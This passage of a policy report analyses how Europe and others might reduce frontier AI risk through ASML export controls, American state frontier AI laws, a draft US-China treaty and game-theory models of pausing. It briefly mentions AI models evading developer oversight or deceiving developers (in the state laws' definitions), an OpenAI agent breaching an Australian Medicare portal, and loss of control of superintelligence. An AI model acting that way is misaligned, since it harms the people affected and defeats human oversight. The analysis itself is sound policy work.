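Their bill, the MATCH Act, would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chip-making equipment. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. In May the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that each country is responsible for its own export law and called the Dutch approach "surgical" (Sjoerdsma, 2026). He still signed up in June to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins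 US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November he said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. The new version would let ASML service the restricted machines with American permission, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If the act becomes law, the Dutch government will still be able to block sales to China that American officials would accept, but it will not be able to allow sales they oppose.

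The stated aim of the Dutch rules has always been national security. According to the Internet Governance Project (2023), the policy behind the 2023 order aimed to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons and other unwanted uses, avoid long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve the Dutch lead in technology. None of these goals concerns AI accidents or loss of control. The Netherlands also profits from faster AI development elsewhere. ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of demand for AI chips.

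### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls have made it harder for China to produce AI chips. Huawei reportedly made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese companies had imported about a million American ones the year before. Industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips on a Chinese wafer are usable, against a usual 80 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. If that was also true in 2025, Huawei would have got about 400,000 chips from the same wafers at the usual rate. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says Chinese manufacturers "are not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have.

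It is much less clear that the controls slowed Chinese AI models. China is about 20 months behind the United States in computing power at recent growth rates, but by most estimates its best models are only three to seven months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have therefore made up for most of their hardware disadvantage, at least on the tasks these comparisons cover. Without the controls, they might have caught up completely, but this can't be tested.

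It probably helped that DeepSeek and others found ways to train strong models with less computing power and could learn from what American developers published. Access to American chips, including legal imports, probably helped too. US senators have questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step to stop Chinese companies from using large chip clusters abroad. Controls on chip-making machines only limit the chips that China makes itself, so they achieve little if Chinese developers can buy, smuggle or rent enough foreign chips.

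Chinese manufacturers also stockpiled machines while they could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023. According to IO+, two Chinese memory-chip makers have enough machines for three years of expansion, so a new sales ban would take years to have its full effect on those two companies.

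Smuggling a complete EUV machine would be a more serious breach. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML that one might be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML denied it, and no public evidence seems to settle the matter. Even if a machine is there, it would probably not produce many chips without ASML's support.

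In the long run, China may need fewer foreign machines. Domestic suppliers' share of its chip-making equipment market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. SMIC is testing a DUV machine from the Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng, and another company, SiCarrier, is reportedly working on EUV. The Hindustan Times article argues that tighter controls would speed up this shift. It cites a lithography specialist who thinks that machines ASML could no longer service would probably pass to a Chinese company. That company could then dismantle them and recruit ASML's local staff. But self-sufficiency was already a central goal of Chinese policy, so it isn't clear how much faster the work could go.

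The controls probably have little effect on the Netherlands' own exposure, because they slow developers who are behind, which doesn't delay the frontier. Chinese open-weight models might take longer to match the best closed ones as a result, which would give defenders a little more time.

### Using the machines to slow everyone

A government worried about advanced AI in general could restrict EUV machines for every buyer, including the factories in Taiwan that supply American developers. On the rough figures above, a complete ban would leave computing power two to four months further behind after its first year than it would otherwise be. That is far more than the few days Europe would gain by halting its own AI development.

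The Dutch government already has some of the legal powers it would need, because its licence rules do not single out China and officials decide each case separately. But it would have to argue that a sale to an ally's chip factory threatens Dutch security because of what an AI developer might later do with the chips. It has never used its export rules this way.

In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warns that countries that miss out on AI's benefits may try to hold the technology back. He thinks export controls on ASML's machines might go against the economic interests of the Netherlands and the EU, but would still be "an appealing desperation move". He means this as a danger that better-prepared governments could avoid, not as advice.

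Negele and colleagues are also cautious. In a report that RAND Europe first published, they conclude that Europe's main levers give it "limited influence" but still matter if governments use them strategically. They mention withholding equipment or maintenance from TSMC only as an extreme scenario, and say explicitly that they are not recommending it.

### The obstacles

ASML depends on American technology. Its laser division, Cymer, is in the United States, as are many of its staff. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology, and Negele and colleagues warn that withholding machines from TSMC could violate the rule. This dependence constrains a Dutch government that wants to sell machines more than one that wants to stop. American officials can block an export by cutting off parts or refusing permission, but cutting off Cymer's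 lasers to punish a Dutch ban would leave America's own chip suppliers with even fewer EUV machines.

The United States could retaliate much more effectively in other areas. Europe relies on it for military protection, cloud services, energy and frontier models. Retaliation would also take effect faster than the ban. In June 2026 an American order cut Europeans off from two frontier models within hours, while a ban on EUV machines would take a year to set American developers back by a few months of growth in computing power. A Dutch government would have to withstand American pressure throughout that year, while Russia is fighting a war in Europe.

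China could retaliate too. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June that a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the country that passed them, and that China plans to list organisations that help enforce such laws. This threat applies most directly to Dutch companies that obey the MATCH Act. A ban on sales to all buyers would not single out China, which already cannot get EUV machines. But restrictions on DUV machines would hurt many Chinese factories that have nothing to do with AI.

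EUV machines also make processors for phones and laptops, so a ban would raise the price of many products besides AI chips and hurt European companies as well as American ones. The Netherlands would lose most of ASML's income from its best machines, and other governments would have a strong reason to fund a rival to ASML.

Other EU governments might not support the Netherlands in this. Export control is still mainly a national power, and according to Mondaq, separate national lists risk creating inconsistent rules across the single market. The European Commission has backed the Dutch against the MATCH Act, but defending a European company's sales is much easier than asking member states to accept retaliation for blocking those sales. Germany's consent would matter most, because the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines.

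### The case for a stronger lever

Some analysts nevertheless regard ASML as the most important chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Three American administrations have pressed the Dutch government over ASML's sales, which would make little sense if Dutch decisions were unimportant. The failure of Nikon and Canon suggests that even a rich country would need many years to replace ASML. American retaliation would hurt Europe, but a long dispute would also hurt American developers, so both sides have reason to avoid one.

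On this view, the power to withhold licences is most useful as a threat. A government could offer reliable deliveries in exchange for access to new models, prompt reports of accidents or outside testing of internal systems. It could also gradually slow its licence decisions instead of announcing a ban. Röttger's proposal to use trade threats to secure European access to models would be more credible if those threats included restricting exports of EUV machines.

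But a threat works only if the other side believes it. American officials know how much the Netherlands would lose, and they have watched it tighten controls under pressure for seven years. The threat would be more believable if Germany, Japan and South Korea joined in making it, since they supply other parts of the chip supply chain and could share the losses. The Netherlands could also use the control much more easily if the United States and China had already agreed to limit frontier development, because it could then help to enforce their agreement instead of defying one of them.

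## California, New York and Illinois: state laws in the country that hosts the developers

Many of the major AI companies have their headquarters in California (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*), so the state can regulate training and internal use where they happen. The Netherlands, by contrast, controls a machine that frontier developers need, but not the developers themselves.

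Illinois is more like Australia. It has no frontier developer and less than half of Australia's population, and it mostly regulates companies based elsewhere. But those companies are in the same country as Illinois, so comparing it with Australia helps to show how much being in the developers' country matters.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, in September 2025, according to Goodwin (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

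### What the laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

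California's SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a system for approving outside AI evaluators. The table follows the statutes as given in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and *SB 813* (2026), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | California SB 813 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
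|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with no clause on location | Auditors that seek state approval | Developers of frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Developers of frontier models; large ones must register to develop, deploy or operate a model in Illinois |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | No threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
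| Yearly revenue at which heavier duties apply | Over $500 million | No threshold | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Main duties | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Yearly reports from approved auditors; no developer has to hire one | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit |
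| Internal use | Covered by the framework and by regular summaries to the state | No duty on developers | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None for developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | As in New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027; approval criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

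The state laws differ most from the EU AI Act in their duties on internal use. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so they also apply to models that a company never releases. The framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight while staff use it. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

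Illinois is the only American state that requires audits of frontier AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. However, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

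SB 813 may help supply auditors, even though it is voluntary. A developer that needs an Illinois audit in 2028 could hire an organisation that California has already approved. The Californian law also gives developers a small incentive to get audited, because courts can take an audit into account when someone sues over harm from an AI system.

The penalties are very low. For the company in the earlier example, with a turnover of $20 billion, releasing a product a month early was worth about $167 million, so it would not wait even if it were sure to be fined $1 million or $3 million. Its maximum fine under the EU AI Act would be $600 million. New York had planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring its law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes.

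The laws probably influence developers more by making their promises public and enforceable. Before SB 53, a company could drop a voluntary safety commitment without breaking any AI safety law. It can still change its safety framework, but it now has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California and Illinois also protect staff who work on these risks when they report violations, and California lets them sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini.

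### The threat to leave

Opponents of state rules have long warned that developers would move away. They made this argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill aimed at models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training such models. Supporters answered that developers could not avoid the bill by moving, because it covered anyone doing business in California. Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose work led to SB 53.

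There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer leaving California because of SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The supporters' argument helps explain why, since SB 53 does not mention where a developer is based or trains its models. The New York law applies to any frontier model operating even partly in the state, so a company that moved to Nevada would still have to obey it unless the company also stopped offering its models in New York.

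Developers could not avoid these laws by leaving one state's market either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because the large developers all operate in those states. About a fifth of Americans live there. Relocation (r) should be close to zero for such laws, whereas it was probably close to 1 for Singapore's data-centre limits.

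*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, expects some services to withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. But he was talking about AI rules in general and thought the costs would fall hardest on small businesses. Those businesses are exempt from the heavier duties in the frontier laws, which apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

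SB 53 also requires too little of developers to properly test their threat to leave. Its preamble says that the major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying changed little for them. A law that could delay a release by several months would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

The threat of companies leaving may also have weakened state laws without any company moving. An earlier version of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law doesn't require them. It isn't clear how much fear of losing companies contributed to this change or to the veto of SB 1047. Illinois had fewer AI jobs to lose, which may have made it easier for legislators there to require audits.

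### The benefit to people elsewhere

A Californian safety rule mostly benefits people outside California. The state has about 39 million people, roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's population. If a serious AI accident were equally likely to hurt anyone in the world, over 99 per cent of the benefit of preventing it would go to people who cannot vote in California. This positive spillover suggests that California will regulate less than the rest of the world would like, because a legislator who counts only local benefits will overlook most of what a strict rule achieves.

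For Europe, the main gain is that these laws cover models its own rules barely reach. In the earlier example, 30 of the 90 units of harm from abroad came from models that companies used only internally or never offered in Europe. Suppose that developers covered by the state laws cause four-fifths of that harm, and that the laws make those developers 5 per cent safer. Europe's exposure then falls by

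0.05 × 24 = 1.2 units

without any action by Europe. The laws could also reduce harm from released models. But 5 per cent may be too generous for laws that mostly require disclosure.

The Medicare breach gives some reason for doubt. SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal, and it evidently did not prevent the breach. The law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach either. Under all three state laws, a "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Nothing in the public account of the breach clearly fits that definition.

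Even if the breach had been reportable, Australia might not have heard about it from California. OpenAI would have had 15 days from finding the breach, until 26 August, to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets the office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. It also exempts the reports from public-records requests. New York's law lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones.

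A state could easily fix this by adding the government of any affected country to the list and lowering the threshold for reports. New York might not need a new law to collect more reports, because the RAISE Act lets its AI office consider additional reporting requirements. But Australians can't vote in New York, so they can only ask for these changes.

### Federal action against state laws

The federal government could take these benefits away. Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws with a federal one, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Opponents of state regulation first tried this in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

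President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that existing federal rules already override some state AI laws.

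Neither action repeals a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to do so, and the task force would have to persuade a court. The task force could argue that a state law burdens trade between states more than the US Constitution allows. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that limiting New York's law to models with some link to the state may help defend it. California's law has no such clause.

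Federal pressure has had some effect even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier bill with the same thresholds as California's. It passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to try again. The pressure doesn't work everywhere, since New York, Illinois and California all adopted AI laws after Trump's order.

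A law passed by Congress would be a much bigger threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three subjects make up most of the state frontier laws, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing duties would survive.

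The elections on 3 November made this kind of pre-emption less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a federal minimum and let states keep more protective laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that she had not published the full text.

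The most likely result for the next two years may be that Congress leaves the state laws alone. Trump can veto a bill that keeps strict state rules, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him (290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate). The Democrats can also block a bill that removes those rules. A deadlock would leave the state laws in force unless a court struck them down. But the two parties might still compromise, and a federal minimum could be weak.

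For people outside the United States, a strong federal law would be better than a few state laws, because it would cover the same developers but have more staff to enforce it and perhaps larger penalties. A weak federal law that pre-empted the state laws would be worse for them than no federal law.

### What Illinois has that Australia lacks

Illinois courts can impose penalties that American developers cannot easily avoid. If a developer hides an incident, the state's attorney general can sue it there. California courts generally have to honour judgments from other states, so the company cannot protect its money by keeping it in San Francisco. But American courts usually refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so Australia can collect only from what the company keeps in Australia.

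This advantage comes from the certainty of the penalty rather than its size. A one-in-200 chance of the maximum EU fine in the earlier example would cost a developer as much on average as a certain $3 million penalty in Illinois. But the EU has to consider whether the US government would retaliate with tariffs on European exports, a risk Illinois doesn't face. Illinois can also raise its penalties without making them harder to collect.

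Access to evidence may matter more than the penalties. From 2028, an auditor working under Illinois law will be able to read a developer's internal safety documents and assess its controls, including those for models it has not released. The European Commission has no clear right to ask about models that are not on the EU market, and Australia's planned regulator would still have to obtain such access.

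Foreign law has one advantage over state law in that Congress cannot pre-empt it. If the FRONTIER Act had passed as introduced, Illinois might have lost its audits, but the EU AI Act would have stayed in force.

A country outside the United States could get some of the same information by asking developers for copies of what they already give the states. If Australia made this a condition of sale, developers would have little extra to prepare. Similarly, if New York accepts a federal reporting rule in place of its own, state law requires developers that use the federal rule to send New York copies of their incident reports when they send them to Washington.

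## Agreements between states: proposals to limit frontier development everywhere

People outside the United States benefit from American state laws but have no say in them. An international agreement would give their governments a say and could limit frontier development in every country at once. Since most of a region's exposure probably comes from abroad (X), such an agreement is the most direct remedy, though also the hardest to get.

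The main obstacle is that a country bears the full loss from its own restraint but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose that ten countries could each adopt a limit that loses the country 10 units and prevents 20 units of harm, spread evenly over all ten. A country that acts alone loses 10 units and avoids only 2 units of harm. If all ten act, each loses 10 and avoids 20, for a net gain of 10. But a country that does nothing while the other nine act gains 18 without giving up anything. Each country therefore has a reason not to adopt the limit, even though all of them would gain from acting together. Economists call this a collective-action problem. An agreement can solve it if each country's restraint depends on the others' and everyone can check who is complying.

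Frontier AI is easier to limit by agreement than most such problems in one respect, because few countries would need to take part. On the earlier estimates, the United States and China together have 82 to 89 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If both halted for a year and nobody took over their work, the formula used for the EU halt gives a delay of at least 300 days, compared with about a week at most for the EU halt.

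### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so companies could not train any new model that crosses either one. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs, and they consider setting it too high a much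 worse mistake than setting it too low.

Governments would enforce the limits mainly by controlling chips, which are expensive, specialised and needed by the thousand. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would visit these facilities to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this checking.

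The 16-chip limit fits the ceiling fairly well. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, 16 would need almost two years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would reach 10^22 in about a week, so someone with a small hidden cluster could easily evade the approval rule.

A fixed ceiling also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the ceiling in just over four years. This is their main reason for proposing to restrict research as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, which would make it easier to monitor.

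A joint council of the United States and China would run the agreement at first. Because the two countries do not trust each other, each would also use its own intelligence agencies to check for cheating. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly all the others, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making machines. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

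For a region such as Europe, the agreement would mostly prevent exposure from growing, because criminals could still use the models that exist today, including open-weight ones. Europeans would lose any medicines and other benefits that larger models might have brought, and the United States would give up its lead.

China would probably object to the inspections. According to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues' *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. The draft partly avoids this problem by checking how chips are used instead of examining finished models. But inspectors would also have to confirm that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, which seems hard to do without learning about the training process.

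Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't enough political support for the full agreement. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and other steps that build confidence between the two sides.

### A coalition begun by middle powers

Middle powers could also limit their own development first, without waiting for the United States and China to agree, and then press both to join. Their own restraint would achieve little, however. All other countries combined have between 11 and 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If they all halted development for a year and none of the work moved elsewhere, the frontier would be delayed by about 40 to 66 days.

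The coalition would therefore have to rely on trade. President Macron of France proposed a mild form of trade pressure in November 2026, in a video message to a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed the call by then. A tougher coalition could close its markets to any developer that kept training larger models.

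An agreement to limit frontier development would be strongest if it included the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply chips and chip-making equipment. If they stopped deliveries to countries that refused to join, no developer could replace these suppliers for years.

But these countries depend on the United States too, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defence. Another Chatham House paper, on AI sovereignty, finds that middle powers are severely constrained on nearly every important input to AI. It adds that even the two superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient, so each side could put pressure on the other. As with a Dutch ban, though, American retaliation would take effect first. President Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, other countries will have fewer computers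 to bargain with.

A coalition would face its own collective-action problem, because the first countries to join would attract most of the retaliation. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing that no trade measure takes effect until countries controlling enough of the chip supply chain have joined. No country would then have to confront the United States alone, though each would still be tempted to let the others sign first.

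### When pausing is in a state's interest

Both plans require the United States and China, at some point, to prefer a limit over a race. Critics say this will never happen, because a country that stops while its rival continues will fall behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that stopping can sometimes be in a country's own interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also concludes that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country.

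In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both sides. A state that pauses is slower but avoids this risk if it wins.

A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing.

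The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys support a wide range of figures. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Median estimates for human extinction alone are around 5 per cent.

If the rival pauses, pausing is the best response when

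C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × p − 1

If the rival races, the condition is stricter:

C ≥ s × W / (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1

Here s is the chance, 0.85, that a racing winner stays in control, and p is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps and equals (1 − s) / σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

Take two equal rivals, so that p is 0.5, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. B is then 1.5, and the two conditions become

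C ≥ 1 / 0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59

C ≥ 0.85 / 0.15 × 3.482 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86

A state should therefore match a rival's pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the rival is racing, the state should pause only if this ratio is at least 8.86. The table shows what a state can expect when C is 5, which is between these two thresholds.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
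|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| State races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Pausing is much better than racing if the rival pauses, and slightly worse if the rival races. Both states would prefer a mutual pause, but neither should pause unless it believes the other will. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. When C is below 1.59, both states race whatever the other does (Preemption), and when C is above 8.86, both pause (Safe Harmony).

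Their fourth situation, Subversion, requires one state to have a clear lead. For example, the leader might win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader then pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. If C is 5, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. A large lead can therefore make a pause easier, while close rivals such as the United States and China need more trust. More uncertainty can also make a pause easier. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal rivals to 0.76 and 2.16.

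The result depends most on the assumption that a state can pause and still win. When both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and does it safely, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to the ban in the draft treaty. If instead a pausing state never wins, and a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each side, matching a pause is worthwhile if C is at least 2.33. But if its rival races, a state gets −0.15C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing, so racing is better by 0.425 however bad the catastrophe would be.

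With that change, equal rivals can never reach Safe Harmony, and the best they can reach is Trust. Persuading leaders that superintelligence is dangerous would not be enough, because each side would still need evidence that the other had stopped. The chip inspections in the draft treaty could supply that evidence. This version still assumes that two racing states are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added to the risk, stopping alone could still make sense.

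Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in 2025. In November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

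### Talks up to early December 2026

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same day, 20 countries including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey proposed exploring an international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability levels (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

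Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After he met President Xi Jinping that month (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the two countries aimed to avoid misunderstandings, compare methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

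Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what these would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

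None of these steps limits how large a model either country may train, but they resemble the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan. A working channel for incidents could build some of the trust that a pause would need. An unwritten promise builds much less trust because nobody can check whether it is kept.

Canada's proposal is more modest than the draft treaty. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney called in September for a "technology stability" body. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the body would evaluate AI models before their release. If the body could only make recommendations,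 it would need developers' cooperation to test their models, and tests before release would not catch accidents like the Medicare breach.

On 3 December Solomon said the board had become more urgent. Days earlier, Canada's government had reported an attack on its systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. But he did not confirm that the board would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

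The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American elections of 3 November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, officials hope a weakened Trump and a voter backlash against technology companies will make agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, saw an opening to discuss the subject with Congress but said it would take time. The Commission is also working through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

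These hopes look optimistic for the next two years. The president still largely controls foreign policy, and ECFR's *Friendlier Congress, restless president* describes the new Congress as friendlier to Europe but with little interest in constraining him abroad. Bertoldi and Buti (2026) point out in *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* that Democrats also lack the 60 Senate votes normally needed to pass AI regulation. A treaty would need even more votes, because two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it.

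At the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. The UN includes nearly every country, but its members disagree about what makes AI dangerous. The split is widest between developed and developing countries, as Goldberg notes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. A framework that all members could accept might barely address frontier training.

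### Whether rules at home help

Supporters of regional rules often defend them as a first step towards international ones. A well-known precedent is the regulation of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs internationally. But the United States was a major producer of CFCs, so the precedent fits California much better than Ireland or Italy, which have no frontier developers to restrain.

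Domestic rules can also train the inspectors an agreement would need, who must be able to judge what a developer is doing without relying on its word. The EU AI Office and Illinois's future auditors will get some practice at this, but they mostly examine documents and models, and the draft treaty depends on knowing how chips are being used. In the November open letter to EU leaders, the signatories ask the EU to develop the ability to verify companies' computing use, which would be much closer to what a treaty needs. They also support Canada's board, so they evidently see no conflict between enforcing the AI Act and seeking a global agreement.

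Some rules give a government something to offer in negotiations. The EU can offer companies easier access to its market if they accept international inspections, and the Dutch can offer reliable deliveries of chipmaking machines. Halting domestic development, however, gives up bargaining power. Europe would lose little, but the United States or China would lose a great deal, so each would want the other to stop at the same time.

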